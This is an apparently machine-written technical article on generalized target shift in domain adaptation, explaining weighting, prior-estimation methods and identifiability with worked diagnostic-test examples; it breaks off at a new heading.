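# Generalized target shift: domain adaptation when class priors and class-conditional features change together

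## What it means for class frequencies and class features to change together

Generalized target shift is a problem in domain adaptation, the part of machine learning that deals with classifiers whose training data differ from the data they are later used on. A classifier is a function h that takes the measured features X of a case, such as a patient's test results or the pixels of an image, and returns a class Y, such as "infected" or "uninfected". Ordinary learning theory gives guarantees only for new cases from the same probability distribution as the training data, but new cases often come from a different one. Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf, in *Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2015), give the example of satellite images, which vary with soil moisture, vegetation and light across regions and seasons.

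We observe both features and classes in the source domain, but only features in the target domain, where the classifier has to work. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) defines a domain as an input space, a set of classes and a probability distribution over the two, and reserves the term domain adaptation for cases in which only the distribution differs. The aim is to find a classifier h with low target risk, which is the average loss over target cases. The loss ℓ(h(x), y) is the penalty for predicting h(x) when the true class is y. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, the risk is the error rate. The target risk can't be measured directly because the target labels are missing.

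### Four kinds of shift

The joint distribution of features and classes factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first product, P(X) describes how common each feature value is, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each class given the features. In the second, P(Y) is the class prior, or the frequency of each class, and P(X|Y) is the class-conditional distribution, or how the features vary within a class. The standard shifts differ in which of these factors can change.

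- Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. A clinic sees older patients with higher readings, but a given reading still implies the same chance of disease.
- Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. The disease becomes more common but looks as it did before.
- Under conditional shift, P(X|Y) changes and P(Y) stays the same. The disease is as common as before but looks different.
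- Under generalized target shift, often shortened to GeTarS, P(Y) and P(X|Y) both change.

Label shift is also called target shift or prior probability shift. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) propose a medical vocabulary that calls it prevalence shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists population drift as a synonym for covariate shift. The meaning of "concept shift" is less settled. Kouw and Loog use it for a change in P(Y|X) under a fixed P(X), and *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) applies it to conditional shift as well.

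The term generalized target shift comes from Kun Zhang and colleagues, in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013). Their definition allows P(X|Y) to change only within certain constraints, because unlabelled target features are not enough to identify an arbitrary change.

### A diagnostic test in two places

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives a hypothetical medical example in which class frequencies and class features both change. A family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and sore throats. One report evaluated the test in a hospital, on 40 infected patients from the ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 controls from the orthopaedic clinic. It was positive for 97% of the infected patients and negative for 97% of the controls. A second report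 evaluated the test in the general population, where 10% had an infection. There it was positive for 72% of the infected people and negative for 92% of the rest.

In this example, the test result is the only feature. In the hospital sample, a positive result means infection with a probability of 96%. If the prevalence falls from 40% to 10% and the test's error rates stay the same, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 78%. This change is label shift, and the hospital researchers caused it by choosing how many people of each class to recruit, which *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives as a typical cause. In the general population, though, a positive result means infection only 50% of the time. The drop from 78% to 50% comes from the change in P(X|Y), and no correction for prevalence can account for it. Infections in the community are often milder, so more infected people are close to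 the test's cut-off, where errors are common.

Hospital data show similar patterns, though less cleanly. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, compared chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana. A neural network trained on Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.802 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on images from the National Institutes of Health. The AUC is the probability that the network ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. This probability does not depend on how common pneumonia is, so the difference in prevalence cannot by itself explain the fall. Some of the fall may come from the labels, which were extracted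 from radiology reports by different text-analysis software at the two sites.

The symptoms of a disease can also change quickly within one country. Ekroth, Patrzylas and colleagues (2022) analysed contact-tracing records from England for December 2021, when the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was displacing Delta. Among people with symptoms, 33.7% of Delta cases reported a loss of smell or taste, against 13.4% of Omicron cases, and a large difference remained after adjustment for age, vaccination and region. A classifier trained to recognise COVID-19 from the symptoms of Delta patients would have faced a different P(X|Y) within weeks. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) also uses COVID-19 to argue that the label shift assumption is too restrictive.

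Label shift is sometimes a good enough approximation. *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* (2025) reports that the distributions of white blood cell and platelet counts, given dengue status, were roughly similar in several datasets. Adjusting for prevalence corrected the predicted probabilities in many comparisons. However, the adjustment required knowing the prevalence at the new site, and attempts to estimate it from that site's data failed.

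### The causal picture

Zhang and colleagues' 2013 paper uses causal knowledge to decide which shift applies to a given problem. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so the arrow runs from Y to X. The 2015 paper by Zhang, Gong and Schölkopf draws the full diagram, with two hidden variables that stand for whatever differs between domains:

W → Y → X ← V

W acts on the class, and could be a local outbreak or a referral policy that sends more sick people to one hospital. V acts on how the class produces the features, and could be a new strain or a different scanner. W alone produces label shift, V alone produces conditional shift, and both together produce generalized target shift. In covariate shift, the arrow between class and features is reversed (W → X → Y), and the domain acts only on the features.

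W and V are independent in this diagram, so learning that an outbreak has raised the infection rate gives no hint about the scanner. P(Y) and P(X|Y) can therefore change separately. The same is not true of P(X) and P(Y|X), because both are built from the same two ingredients:

P(X) = Σ_y P(X|Y=y) P(Y=y)

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

Changing either the class frequencies or the class features generally changes both P(X) and P(Y|X). In the throat-infection example, the share of positive tests falls from 40.6% in the hospital sample to 14.4% in the general population, while the probability of infection after a positive test falls from 96% to 50%. In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2016) treat this dependence as useful. The target's P(X) can be observed without labels, and because it changes together with P(Y|X), it gives some information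 about the P(Y|X) that the classifier needs. If the features caused the class instead, P(X) would give no information about a change in P(Y|X).

It is not always obvious whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether digitally editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Editing a photo of a skin lesion would not change its biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. But it could change whether a doctor grades the lesion "suspicious" by eye, so there the image causes the label. Two datasets of the same lesions can therefore require different assumptions if they were labeled in different ways.

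Knowing the causal direction is not enough to identify the type of shift, because the way patients reach a clinic also affects the data. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) describes hypothetical clinics that receive patients according to the severity of their symptoms. The disease (Y) still causes the symptoms (X), but selection depends only on X, so P(Y|X) is the same in every clinic and the clinics differ by covariate shift.

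The assumption that P(Y) and P(X|Y) change independently is also open to question. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three found that a test's sensitivity or specificity varied with prevalence. Places with more disease often have more severe disease, in which case a single cause changes both P(Y) and P(X|Y). This line of work is still usually described in terms of independent changes, as in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026).

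### Weighting the source examples

If the two distributions were known, there would be an exact way to compute the target risk from source examples. Write the risk as an average over the target distribution, then multiply and divide by the source distribution:

R_T(h) = Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) P_T(x, y) dx

= Σ_y ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) [P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y)] P_S(x, y) dx

The last line is an average over the source, in which each example's loss is multiplied by the ratio in brackets, its importance weight. Factoring both joint distributions by class splits the weight in two:

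P_T(x, y) / P_S(x, y) = β(y) γ(x, y), where β(y) = P_T(y) / P_S(y) and γ(x, y) = P_T(x|y) / P_S(x|y)

Training then consists of choosing the h with the smallest weighted average loss on the source data. For the throat-infection test, with the hospital as source and the general population as target, the numbers are these:

| Case | Share of source | Share of target | β | γ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
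| Infected, positive test | 38.8% | 7.2% | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.19 |
| Infected, negative test | 1.2% | 2.8% | 0.25 | 9.33 | 2.33 |
| Uninfected, positive test | 1.8% | 7.2% | 1.50 | 2.67 | 4.00 |
| Uninfected, negative test | 58.2% | 82.8% | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1.42 |

The rule that everyone with a positive test is infected is wrong for 3% of the hospital sample. Weighting by β alone, which is correct under label shift, gives an estimated error of 3% in the general population as well. The full weights give the true error, 10%, which is no better than that of declaring everybody uninfected.

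β is much easier to obtain than γ, because it is one number per class and a prevalence survey can supply it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* likewise describes differences in prevalence as easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models. Under label shift, γ equals 1 everywhere, so only β is needed. Covariate shift is also convenient, because its weight reduces to P_T(x) / P_S(x), which involves only features, and these are available in both domains.

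The factor γ has neither advantage. Its numerator is the distribution of features within each target class, and estimating that directly requires knowing which class each target case belongs to. The table could include γ only because the second report had checked who was infected. For each class, γ is also a function rather than a single number. For X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels, the size Zech and colleagues used, that function has about 50,000 variables.

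Weighting also has a limit that labels would not remove, because it can change how much a source example counts but cannot create one. At feature values where a class has cases in the target but none in the source, computing γ requires division by zero. Zhang and colleagues (2020) note that source data often fail to cover the target. The weights can be unstable even without such gaps. Kouw and Loog consider a source feature with a normal distribution of variance 1 and a target feature with the same mean and a larger variance. Once the target variance exceeds 2, the variance of the weights is infinite, and in a finite sample one example is likely to receive a very large weight while the rest count for almost nothing. A difference in means also increases the variance of the weights, to about 8,100 for two normal distributions of variance 1 with means three units apart.

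### Moving the examples instead

Suppose that a blood marker is between 10 and 20 in infected patients at the source hospital, and that a new strain raises it by 15 units at the target hospital, to between 25 and 35. Reweighting the source data cannot produce an infected patient with a reading of 30. Adding 15 to the reading of every infected source patient can, and it leaves the class labels unchanged.

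Sample transformation generalizes this step. Let τ(x, y) be a map that turns a source case of class y into a typical case of that class in the target, so that the transformed features have the distribution P_T(X|Y=y). The target risk is then

R_T(h) = average over source examples of β(y) ℓ(h(τ(x, y)), y)

The factor γ is gone. The weight β remains, because moving a class's examples does not change how many there are. It still requires every target class to occur in the source, but the source and target features of a class no longer need to overlap.

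The transformation τ, however, must come from a family chosen in advance, and it can represent only the changes in that family, whereas weights can represent any change as long as the supports overlap. Castro and colleagues argue that changes in how a disease manifests itself cannot be corrected without strong parametric assumptions of this sort. The 2013 paper uses a location-scale transformation, which rescales and shifts each feature separately and may differ by class. Because there are no labelled target cases, the method adjusts the weights and the transformation until the altered source data match the target's feature distribution, P_T(X).

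## Why unlabelled features cannot separate the two changes

The 2013 method can match P_T(X) with the wrong weights and transformation, because many combinations of class frequencies and class-conditional feature distributions produce the same P_T(X), even when X is a single yes-or-no feature.

### Four explanations for the same data

Suppose two hospitals use the same test for an infection. X = 1 means a positive result and Y = 1 means an infected patient. At the source hospital, half of the patients are infected, and the test is positive for 80% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected. At the target hospital, 62% of the results are positive, and nobody has checked who is infected.

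Three unknown numbers describe the target: the class prior π = P_T(Y=1) and the rates of positive results in the two classes, t' = P_T(X=1|Y=1) and f' = P_T(X=1|Y=0). The data give only one equation for them:

π t' + (1 − π) f' = 0.62

Any of these events could have produced the 62%:

- An outbreak has made the infection more common, and the test works as before. This is label shift.
- Family doctors run the test first and refer more of the patients who test positive. A positive result still means infection with a probability of 80%, so this is covariate shift.
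- The laboratory has lowered the test's cut-off, so more patients of both classes test positive. The infection is as common as before, and this is conditional shift.
- The hospital's software stores positive results as 0 and negative results as 1, and the infection is rarer than at the source. Both P(Y) and P(X|Y) have changed.

| Explanation | π | t' | f' | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
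| Outbreak | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Referral by test result | 0.572 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Lower cut-off | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Reversed coding | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. For the outbreak, for example, P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.70 × 0.80 / 0.62 = 0.90.

If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to predict the more probable class. In the first three cases, this means predicting infection when the recorded value is 1, and the rule is wrong for 20% to 22% of patients. If the coding is reversed, the same rule is wrong for 80% of patients.

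The first three explanations also lead to different decisions when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose that missing an infection is three times as bad as treating a healthy patient, so that treatment is worthwhile when the probability of infection exceeds 25%. Under the outbreak explanation, the hospital should treat everybody, because even patients with a negative result have a 37% chance of infection. Under the referral and cut-off explanations, it should treat only patients with a positive result.

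The argument extends to any features, including images. Let η(x) be any function with values between 0 and 1, and suppose that it is the target's P(Y=1|X=x). The joint distribution is then

P_T(X=x, Y=1) = η(x) P_T(X=x)

P_T(X=x, Y=0) = (1 − η(x)) P_T(X=x)

The two lines add up to P_T(X=x) whatever η is, so every choice of η fits the unlabelled data perfectly. The source labels rule out none of these choices unless some assumption connects the two domains. Collecting more target cases makes the estimate of P_T(X) more precise but does not restrict η. Richer features make the problem worse, because a feature with K values leaves all K values of η free.

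Knowing the target's class prior would not be enough either. If a survey established that π is 0.50, the equation would reduce to t' + f' = 1.24, and P(Y=1|X=1) could still be anything from 0.19 to 0.81. Zhang and colleagues (2020) therefore describe conditional shift as ill-posed in general.

### Choosing covariate shift

The standard corrections each select one row of the table. Covariate-shift reweighting selects the second. Its weight, P_T(x) / P_S(x), is 0.62 / 0.50 = 1.24 for a positive result and 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76 for a negative one. The implied target prior is the average of the source probabilities P_S(Y=1|X=x) over the target cases:

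π = 0.80 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.38 = 0.572

This calculation is simple for one binary feature, but *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* describes several difficulties in realistic problems. The source probabilities have to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases with a predicted probability of 80% belong to the class. They also have to be accurate where the target cases lie, and the source may have few examples there.

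The covariate shift assumption can also fail when the features are simplified. Suppose that the probability of infection is 40% after a medium reading and 90% after a high one, in both domains, and that a classifier flags both. If medium and high readings are equally common among flagged source patients, 65% of those patients are infected. If high readings are three times as common as medium ones among flagged target patients, 77.5% are infected. P(Y|X) is therefore the same in both domains when X is the full reading but not when X is the flag, and assuming covariate shift with the flag alone would give the wrong target prior. The label shift assumption still holds after simplification, because if P(X|Y) is the same in both domains, so is the distribution of anything computed from X within each class.

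When P(Y|X) does change, methods that assume covariate shift become biased. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tested several estimators in simulations, including ones that also correct for selective labelling. All became more biased as the target's P(Y|X) moved away from the source's, although some were consistently better than others.

### The confusion-matrix estimator

The confusion-matrix estimator gives the answer in the first row of the table. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) developed it for modern classifiers in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and called it black box shift estimation. They learned after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

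Take a fixed classifier h, trained on source data. Let t be its true positive rate, the share of infected source patients whom it classifies as infected, and let f be its false positive rate, the share of uninfected source patients whom it classifies as infected. The prediction depends only on the features, so under label shift both rates are the same in the target. If q is the share of target cases that h classifies as infected, then

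q = π t + (1 − π) f

and therefore

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

All three quantities on the right are observable. In the hospital example, where the prediction is the test result, the estimate is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70.

With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a system of linear equations. The confusion matrix C contains the source frequency of each combination of predicted and true class, and the vector μ contains the target frequency of each predicted class:

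C_ij = P_S(h(X)=i, Y=j), μ_i = P_T(h(X)=i)

C w = μ, so w = C⁻¹ μ

The entries of w are the class weights β(y). In the example, they are 1.4 for infected patients and 0.6 for uninfected patients. One can then train a new classifier on source data with these weights.

The method needs label shift, source examples of every class that occurs in the target, and an invertible confusion matrix. The last condition fails if the classifier can't distinguish some of the classes at all. Otherwise the classifier may be inaccurate or badly calibrated. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true weights as the samples grow. With n labelled source cases, m unlabelled target cases and k classes, their bound on the squared error is proportional to

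(1 / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

where σ is the smallest singular value of C, a measure of how well the classifier separates the classes. With two equally common source classes and equal error rates, σ = (t − f) / 2. A weak classifier therefore requires much more data.

The experiments resampled MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, to change the class frequencies, so label shift held by construction. They support the method under its own assumption but do not test what happens when the class features change.

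### Expectation-maximization for priors

Expectation-maximization, or EM, estimates the prior from the classifier's probabilities instead of its final decisions. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, set out the procedure, which starts from the source prior and alternates between two steps. The first recalculates the class probabilities of every target case x_i under the current prior estimate π⁽ˢ⁾:

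p⁽ˢ⁾(y|x_i) ∝ P_S(y|x_i) π⁽ˢ⁾(y) / P_S(y)

The sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The second step averages these probabilities over all target cases to get the new prior. The steps repeat until the estimate stops changing.

In the hospital example, the first pass of EM gives 0.572 because it averages the unmodified source probabilities, as the covariate-shift calculation does. EM then uses this value to revise each patient's probability. The next estimates are 0.617 and 0.646, and the sequence converges to 0.70. Under covariate shift, 0.572 would be the correct answer, and the later passes would make the estimate worse.

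EM estimates the prior under which the target features are most likely, given the source's P(X|Y). This is equivalent to finding the mixture of the source's class-conditional feature distributions that is closest to the target feature distribution in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the class-conditional distributions have changed, the best-fitting prior may differ from the true one.

Maximum-likelihood estimation with EM also needs the classifier's probabilities to be calibrated, unlike the confusion-matrix estimator. Neural networks are often overconfident, and *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) discusses earlier evidence that EM does worse than the confusion-matrix estimator when applied naively. Sipka and colleagues describe a correction that rescales the network's scores and adds a separate constant for each class. In earlier experiments, EM with this correction outperformed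 classifiers retrained with confusion-matrix weights.

*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that these two approaches still dominate the field and proposes a third, which also takes P(X|Y) as fixed. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025) make the same assumption in *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* and derive estimates with the smallest possible statistical variability. Greater precision reduces the random error in the estimated prior, but it cannot correct an error caused by using the wrong P(X|Y).

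### When the class features have also changed

The size of that error is easy to calculate for the confusion-matrix estimator. Suppose that the true and false positive rates have moved from t and f to t' and f'. The share of positive predictions in the target is now πt' + (1 − π)f', but the estimator still uses the source rates, so the estimate is

π̂ = (π t' + (1 − π) f' − f) / (t − f)

Subtracting the true prior gives the error:

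π̂ − π = [π (t' − t) + (1 − π) (f' − f)] / (t − f)

The numerator is the average change in the two rates, weighted by the target prior. If the lower cut-off explains the 62%, the numerator is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.12, and dividing by 0.60 gives an error of 0.20. The hospital would estimate a prior of 0.70 when the true prior is 0.50. More data would not reduce the error, because none of the terms depends on the sample size.

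The denominator makes the error larger for weak classifiers. In each row below, the true target prior is 0.50 and both rates have risen by five percentage points:

| Source t | Source f | t − f | Estimated prior | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the last row, a five-point change produces an estimate that every patient is infected. Small mistakes in measuring the source rates have a similar effect, and *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting the confusion matrix can amplify slight errors in it. As a safeguard, Lipton and colleagues' algorithm sets all weights to 1 if σ is below a chosen threshold, which leaves the classifier uncorrected. This avoids the worst amplification but does not correct for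 the changes in t and f.

The two parts of the numerator can also cancel, so the estimated prior can be accurate even when the corrected classifier is not. In the throat-infection example, the estimated prior for the general population is (0.144 − 0.03) / (0.97 − 0.03) = 0.12, close to the true 0.10. But a label-shift correction with this prior puts the probability of infection after a positive result at 82%, when the correct figure is 50%.

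If t > f and neither rate has changed by more than ε, the error in the prior is at most ε / (t − f). This gives some support to the advice of Lipton and colleagues to try their correction early even when label shift doesn't hold exactly. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) use a related assumption in *RLSbench* called relaxed label shift, in which P(Y) may change freely but each class's P(X|Y) may move only a small distance. They point out that such a bound is hard to verify with finite samples. If the classes are clearly different in the source, even unlimited unlabelled target cases cannot verify it, because there are always choices of η that make the class features very different from those in the source.

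The maximum-likelihood approach has comparable guarantees. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, considers a target in which a fraction λ of cases comes from an arbitrary other distribution. If the source class distributions are known exactly, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

c ‖π̂ − π‖₁² ≤ λ + (k log(n/k) + ξ) / n

Here π and π̂ are the lists of true and estimated class frequencies among the uncontaminated cases, n is the number of target cases, and c is a constant that depends on how distinct the classes are. The second term shrinks as n grows, but λ does not. Lecestre describes the estimate as robust as long as λ is small compared with k log(n/k) / n. With two classes (k = 2) and 10,000 target cases, that quantity is 0.17%, or 17 cases.

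When the assumed class distributions are wrong, the bound replaces λ with the largest squared Hellinger distance between an assumed class distribution and the true one. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The result covers small departures from label shift, but if a new strain or scanner changes a whole class, the bound may be too loose to be useful. The analysis also requires the class distributions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. Without this condition, the prior cannot be identified even when label shift holds exactly.

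### What unlabelled data can test

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. If P(X|Y) is the same in both domains, the target feature distribution must be a mixture of the source class distributions. With the binary test, the share of positive results must then lie between 20%, when nobody is infected, and 80%, when everybody is. The observed 62% is within this range, so it is no evidence against label shift.

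Sipka and colleagues use the same two rates in an example outside the range. If every target prediction is positive, the estimated prior is (1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 4/3, and the other class has a prior of −1/3. They attribute such results to sampling error and propose an estimator that considers only valid priors. In a large sample, though, an impossible prior is strong evidence that the test's error rates have changed. An estimator restricted to valid priors would return 1 here, and a user who saw only that number would miss this evidence.

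More detailed features allow a stricter test. Suppose that the reading can be low, medium or high, with these source frequencies:

- Infected patients: 10% low, 30% medium, 60% high
- Uninfected patients: 60% low, 30% medium, 10% high

Under label shift, 30% of target readings must be medium whatever the prior is, so label shift is false if 45% are medium. If the target readings are instead 25% low, 30% medium and 45% high, label shift with a prior of 0.70 reproduces them exactly. An unchanged prior of 0.50 also reproduces them if the proportions of low, medium and high readings are now 5%, 25% and 70% among infected patients and 45%, 35% and 20% among uninfected patients. Target readings that fit label shift therefore do not confirm it.

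Lipton and colleagues suggest a general version of this test. It weights the source examples by estimated class weights, then compares their features with those of the target using a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two cases. Under label shift, the remaining difference should be no larger than sampling error would produce. The comparison has to include more than the classifier's predicted classes, because the estimator sets the weights to make the frequencies of those classes match. The frequencies will therefore match even if label shift does not hold, unless the solution includes a negative weight.

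Covariate shift has no comparable test. Reweighting the source by P_T(x) / P_S(x) reproduces the target feature distribution exactly wherever the source has data, which leaves no mismatch that could be evidence against the assumption. Weaker assumptions can also fit, such as factorizable joint shift, where the importance weight is a function of the features times a function of the class.

Tests for a change in the class prior also depend on P(X|Y) staying fixed. Lipton and colleagues compare the classifier's predictions in the two domains. In an experiment on handwritten digits, this detected the removal of half the examples of one digit more reliably than a kernel test on the images. Under label shift, where P(X|Y) is fixed, a difference in predictions means that the prior has changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) also requires a fixed P(X|Y) before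 treating a change in the features as a change in the prior. Without that assumption, a test can report a change in the prior when there is none, as when a lower cut-off raises the share of positive results from 50% to 62%. It can also miss a real change, because the share stays at 50% if the prior rises to 0.80 while t' falls to 0.60 and f' to 0.10.

### Impossibility results

General theorems reach similar conclusions for any learning algorithm that has no target labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions:

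- covariate shift
- similar feature distributions in the two domains, as judged by the available classifiers
- the existence of one classifier with low error in both domains

They proved that covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions does not guarantee success. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that with covariate shift and similar features, the error can exceed 1/2 with high probability, and that covariate shift is redundant when the other two assumptions hold.

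A small example shows that covariate shift can hold without helping. Suppose all source readings are even hundredths (0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on) and all target readings are odd hundredths. Any rule that divides patients at a cut-off selects almost the same share in both domains, so the feature distributions look similar. Covariate shift also holds, because no reading occurs in both domains and so none can have different label probabilities in the two. Yet every source patient could be uninfected and every target patient infected. The third assumption would then fail, and nobody can check it without target labels, because it concerns the error in the target.

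Ben-David and colleagues also found pairs of problems whose available data look identical, but where reweighting the source to match the target features greatly improves the result in one problem and greatly worsens it in the other. So a good match between the features is not evidence that reweighting has helped.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner showed that even when very strong assumptions hold, the number of samples required can grow without limit as the number of possible feature values increases. They also found settings in which most of the sample can be unlabelled target cases, so these cases are useful once an assumption connects the domains.

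*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to classifiers that may return several plausible classes. The returned set should include the true class in, say, 90% of cases from each class. The paper constructs two targets with the same source data and identical features, which differ only in whether one group of cases belongs to a given class. A method without target labels has to return the same sets for both. To be reliable in each, it must include the class for that group, which makes the sets unnecessarily large in the target where the group doesn't belong to it.

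They propose labelling some target cases. With two classes, 90% coverage and 90% confidence, their procedure needs at least 36 labelled cases per class before it can set a useful threshold. Halving the permitted error in the threshold roughly quadruples the number of labels required.

In the hospital example, the number of labels needed depends on which explanations we want to tell apart. Checking 20 patients with a recorded 1 would almost certainly reveal reversed coding, since about two of them would be infected instead of 15 or more. Distinguishing referral by test result from a lower cut-off would take about 240 such patients at 5% significance and 80% power, because the expected infection rates are close, at 80% and 73%.

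## The location-scale assumption and when it identifies the shift

In place of target labels, *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* relies on an assumption about how each class can change. If X comes from source class y, then

w(y) · X + b(y)

must have the distribution P_T(X|Y=y). With d features, w(y) and b(y) are lists of d numbers, a scale w_j(y) and a displacement b_j(y) for each feature j. Two classes and ten features therefore give 40 unknown numbers, plus one for the class prior. Label shift is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every displacement is 0.

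For the binary test in the previous section, this assumption removes nearly all the ambiguity. Results coded 0 or 1 must still be 0 or 1 after the transformation, so with a nonzero scale, each class's results either stay the same (w = 1, b = 0) or swap (w = −1, b = 1). Each class then has a positive rate of 80% or 20%, and only the outbreak and the reversed coding can produce 62% positive results. If the scales must be positive, the outbreak is the only possible explanation.

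The assumption excludes the lower cut-off here, but it might not if X were the underlying reading, because lowering the cut-off by five units has the same effect as raising every reading by five, which is a displacement. So whether the assumption holds can depend on how the features are recorded.

### What the transformation preserves

A location-scale transformation changes the mean and spread of each feature within a class but not the shape of its distribution. A distribution with one peak still has one peak, and a long tail stays long, though a negative scale moves it to the other side. The transformation also preserves the dependence between features. If two features have a correlation of 0.8 within a source class, their correlation within the same target class is 0.8, or −0.8 if exactly one of the two scales is negative.

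Changes in measurement often have this form. Doubling a sensor's gain multiplies its output by two, and an error in its zero point adds a constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does both (1.8X + 32). Brighter light has a similar effect on the pixels of a photograph, at least until they saturate. Gong and colleagues (2016) also consider WiFi signals, whose recorded strength varies with the receiving device.

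A change in gain usually affects all classes equally, but the assumption also allows changes that differ by class. For instance, rain can darken bare soil in a satellite image more than it darkens a lake. Zhang and colleagues (2015) report that the location-scale method did much better than the alternatives on satellite images.

### From a matched mixture to the classes

Let P_(w,b)(x|y) be the distribution of source class y after the transformation. If the assumption is true, the target features have the distribution

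P_T(x) = Σ_y π(y) P_(w,b)(x|y)

for the true prior π and the true transformation (w, b). A candidate solution is any prior π' and transformation (w', b') that reproduce P_T(x). Theorems 2 and 3 of the 2013 paper give conditions under which a perfect match must be the correct one. Theorem 2 is for conditional shift and Theorem 3 for generalized target shift.

The argument for the general case has four steps.

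1. Subtract the candidate mixture from the true one. Both equal P_T(x), so Σ_y D_y(x) = 0, where D_y(x) = π(y) P_(w,b)(x|y) − π'(y) P_(w',b')(x|y).
2. Assume that differences belonging to separate classes cannot cancel. Then D_y(x) = 0 for every class.
3. Add up D_y(x) over all x. Each distribution has a total of 1, so π(y) = π'(y).
4. Divide by π(y). For every class that occurs in the target, P_(w,b)(x|y) = P_(w',b')(x|y).

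Under conditional shift, step 3 is unnecessary.

The linear-independence condition justifies step 2. Take any two allowed transformations and, for each class, any two coefficients λ_y and λ'_y that are not both zero. The functions

λ_y P_(w,b)(x|y) + λ'_y P_(w',b')(x|y), one for each class,

must be linearly independent. The differences D_y have this form, with λ_y = π(y) and λ'_y = −π'(y).

Taken literally, this condition can never be satisfied. If the two transformations are identical and λ'_y = −λ_y, every function in the list is zero, and zero functions are never linearly independent. The 2013 wording does not exclude this case, but Zhang and colleagues (2015) and Gong and colleagues (2016) add the words "if they are not zero". For the proof to work, this must mean that the nonzero functions are linearly independent even when others are zero. Otherwise, with three classes, D_1 could be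 zero while D_2 and D_3 cancelled each other.

Scales of zero cause a similar problem. Qiu, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban note in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) that the 2013 definition allows zero scales because it does not require the matrix of scales to be invertible. A zero scale gives every case in a class the same value. If all scales can be zero, any two classes can collapse onto the same point, and the condition fails for every dataset. Qiu and colleagues require invertibility to make their analysis tractable, but identification without labels also needs nonzero scales.

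Even then, the theorems identify the class distributions but not necessarily the transformation. Reflecting a normal distribution about its mean leaves it unchanged, so two different choices of w and b can describe the same target class, and the best classifier is the same for both.

### Why every allowed transformation matters

Under label shift, linearly independent source class distributions are enough to identify the shift, because only the class proportions can change. Here the method may also transform each class, so two classes that look very different in the source can become identical during the search. If they do, the target mixture doesn't determine which part belongs to which class.

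The required condition depends on what kind of change is allowed. In *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, Lang and Liu assume that one unknown function h(x) multiplies the feature distribution of every class:

P_T(x|y) = h(x) P_S(x|y)

Ordinary linear independence of the source classes is then enough, if every class occurs in the target. Multiplying by h can make high readings more common in all classes, but it cannot swap two classes, because the ratio between their distributions at each x stays the same.

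### One normal feature

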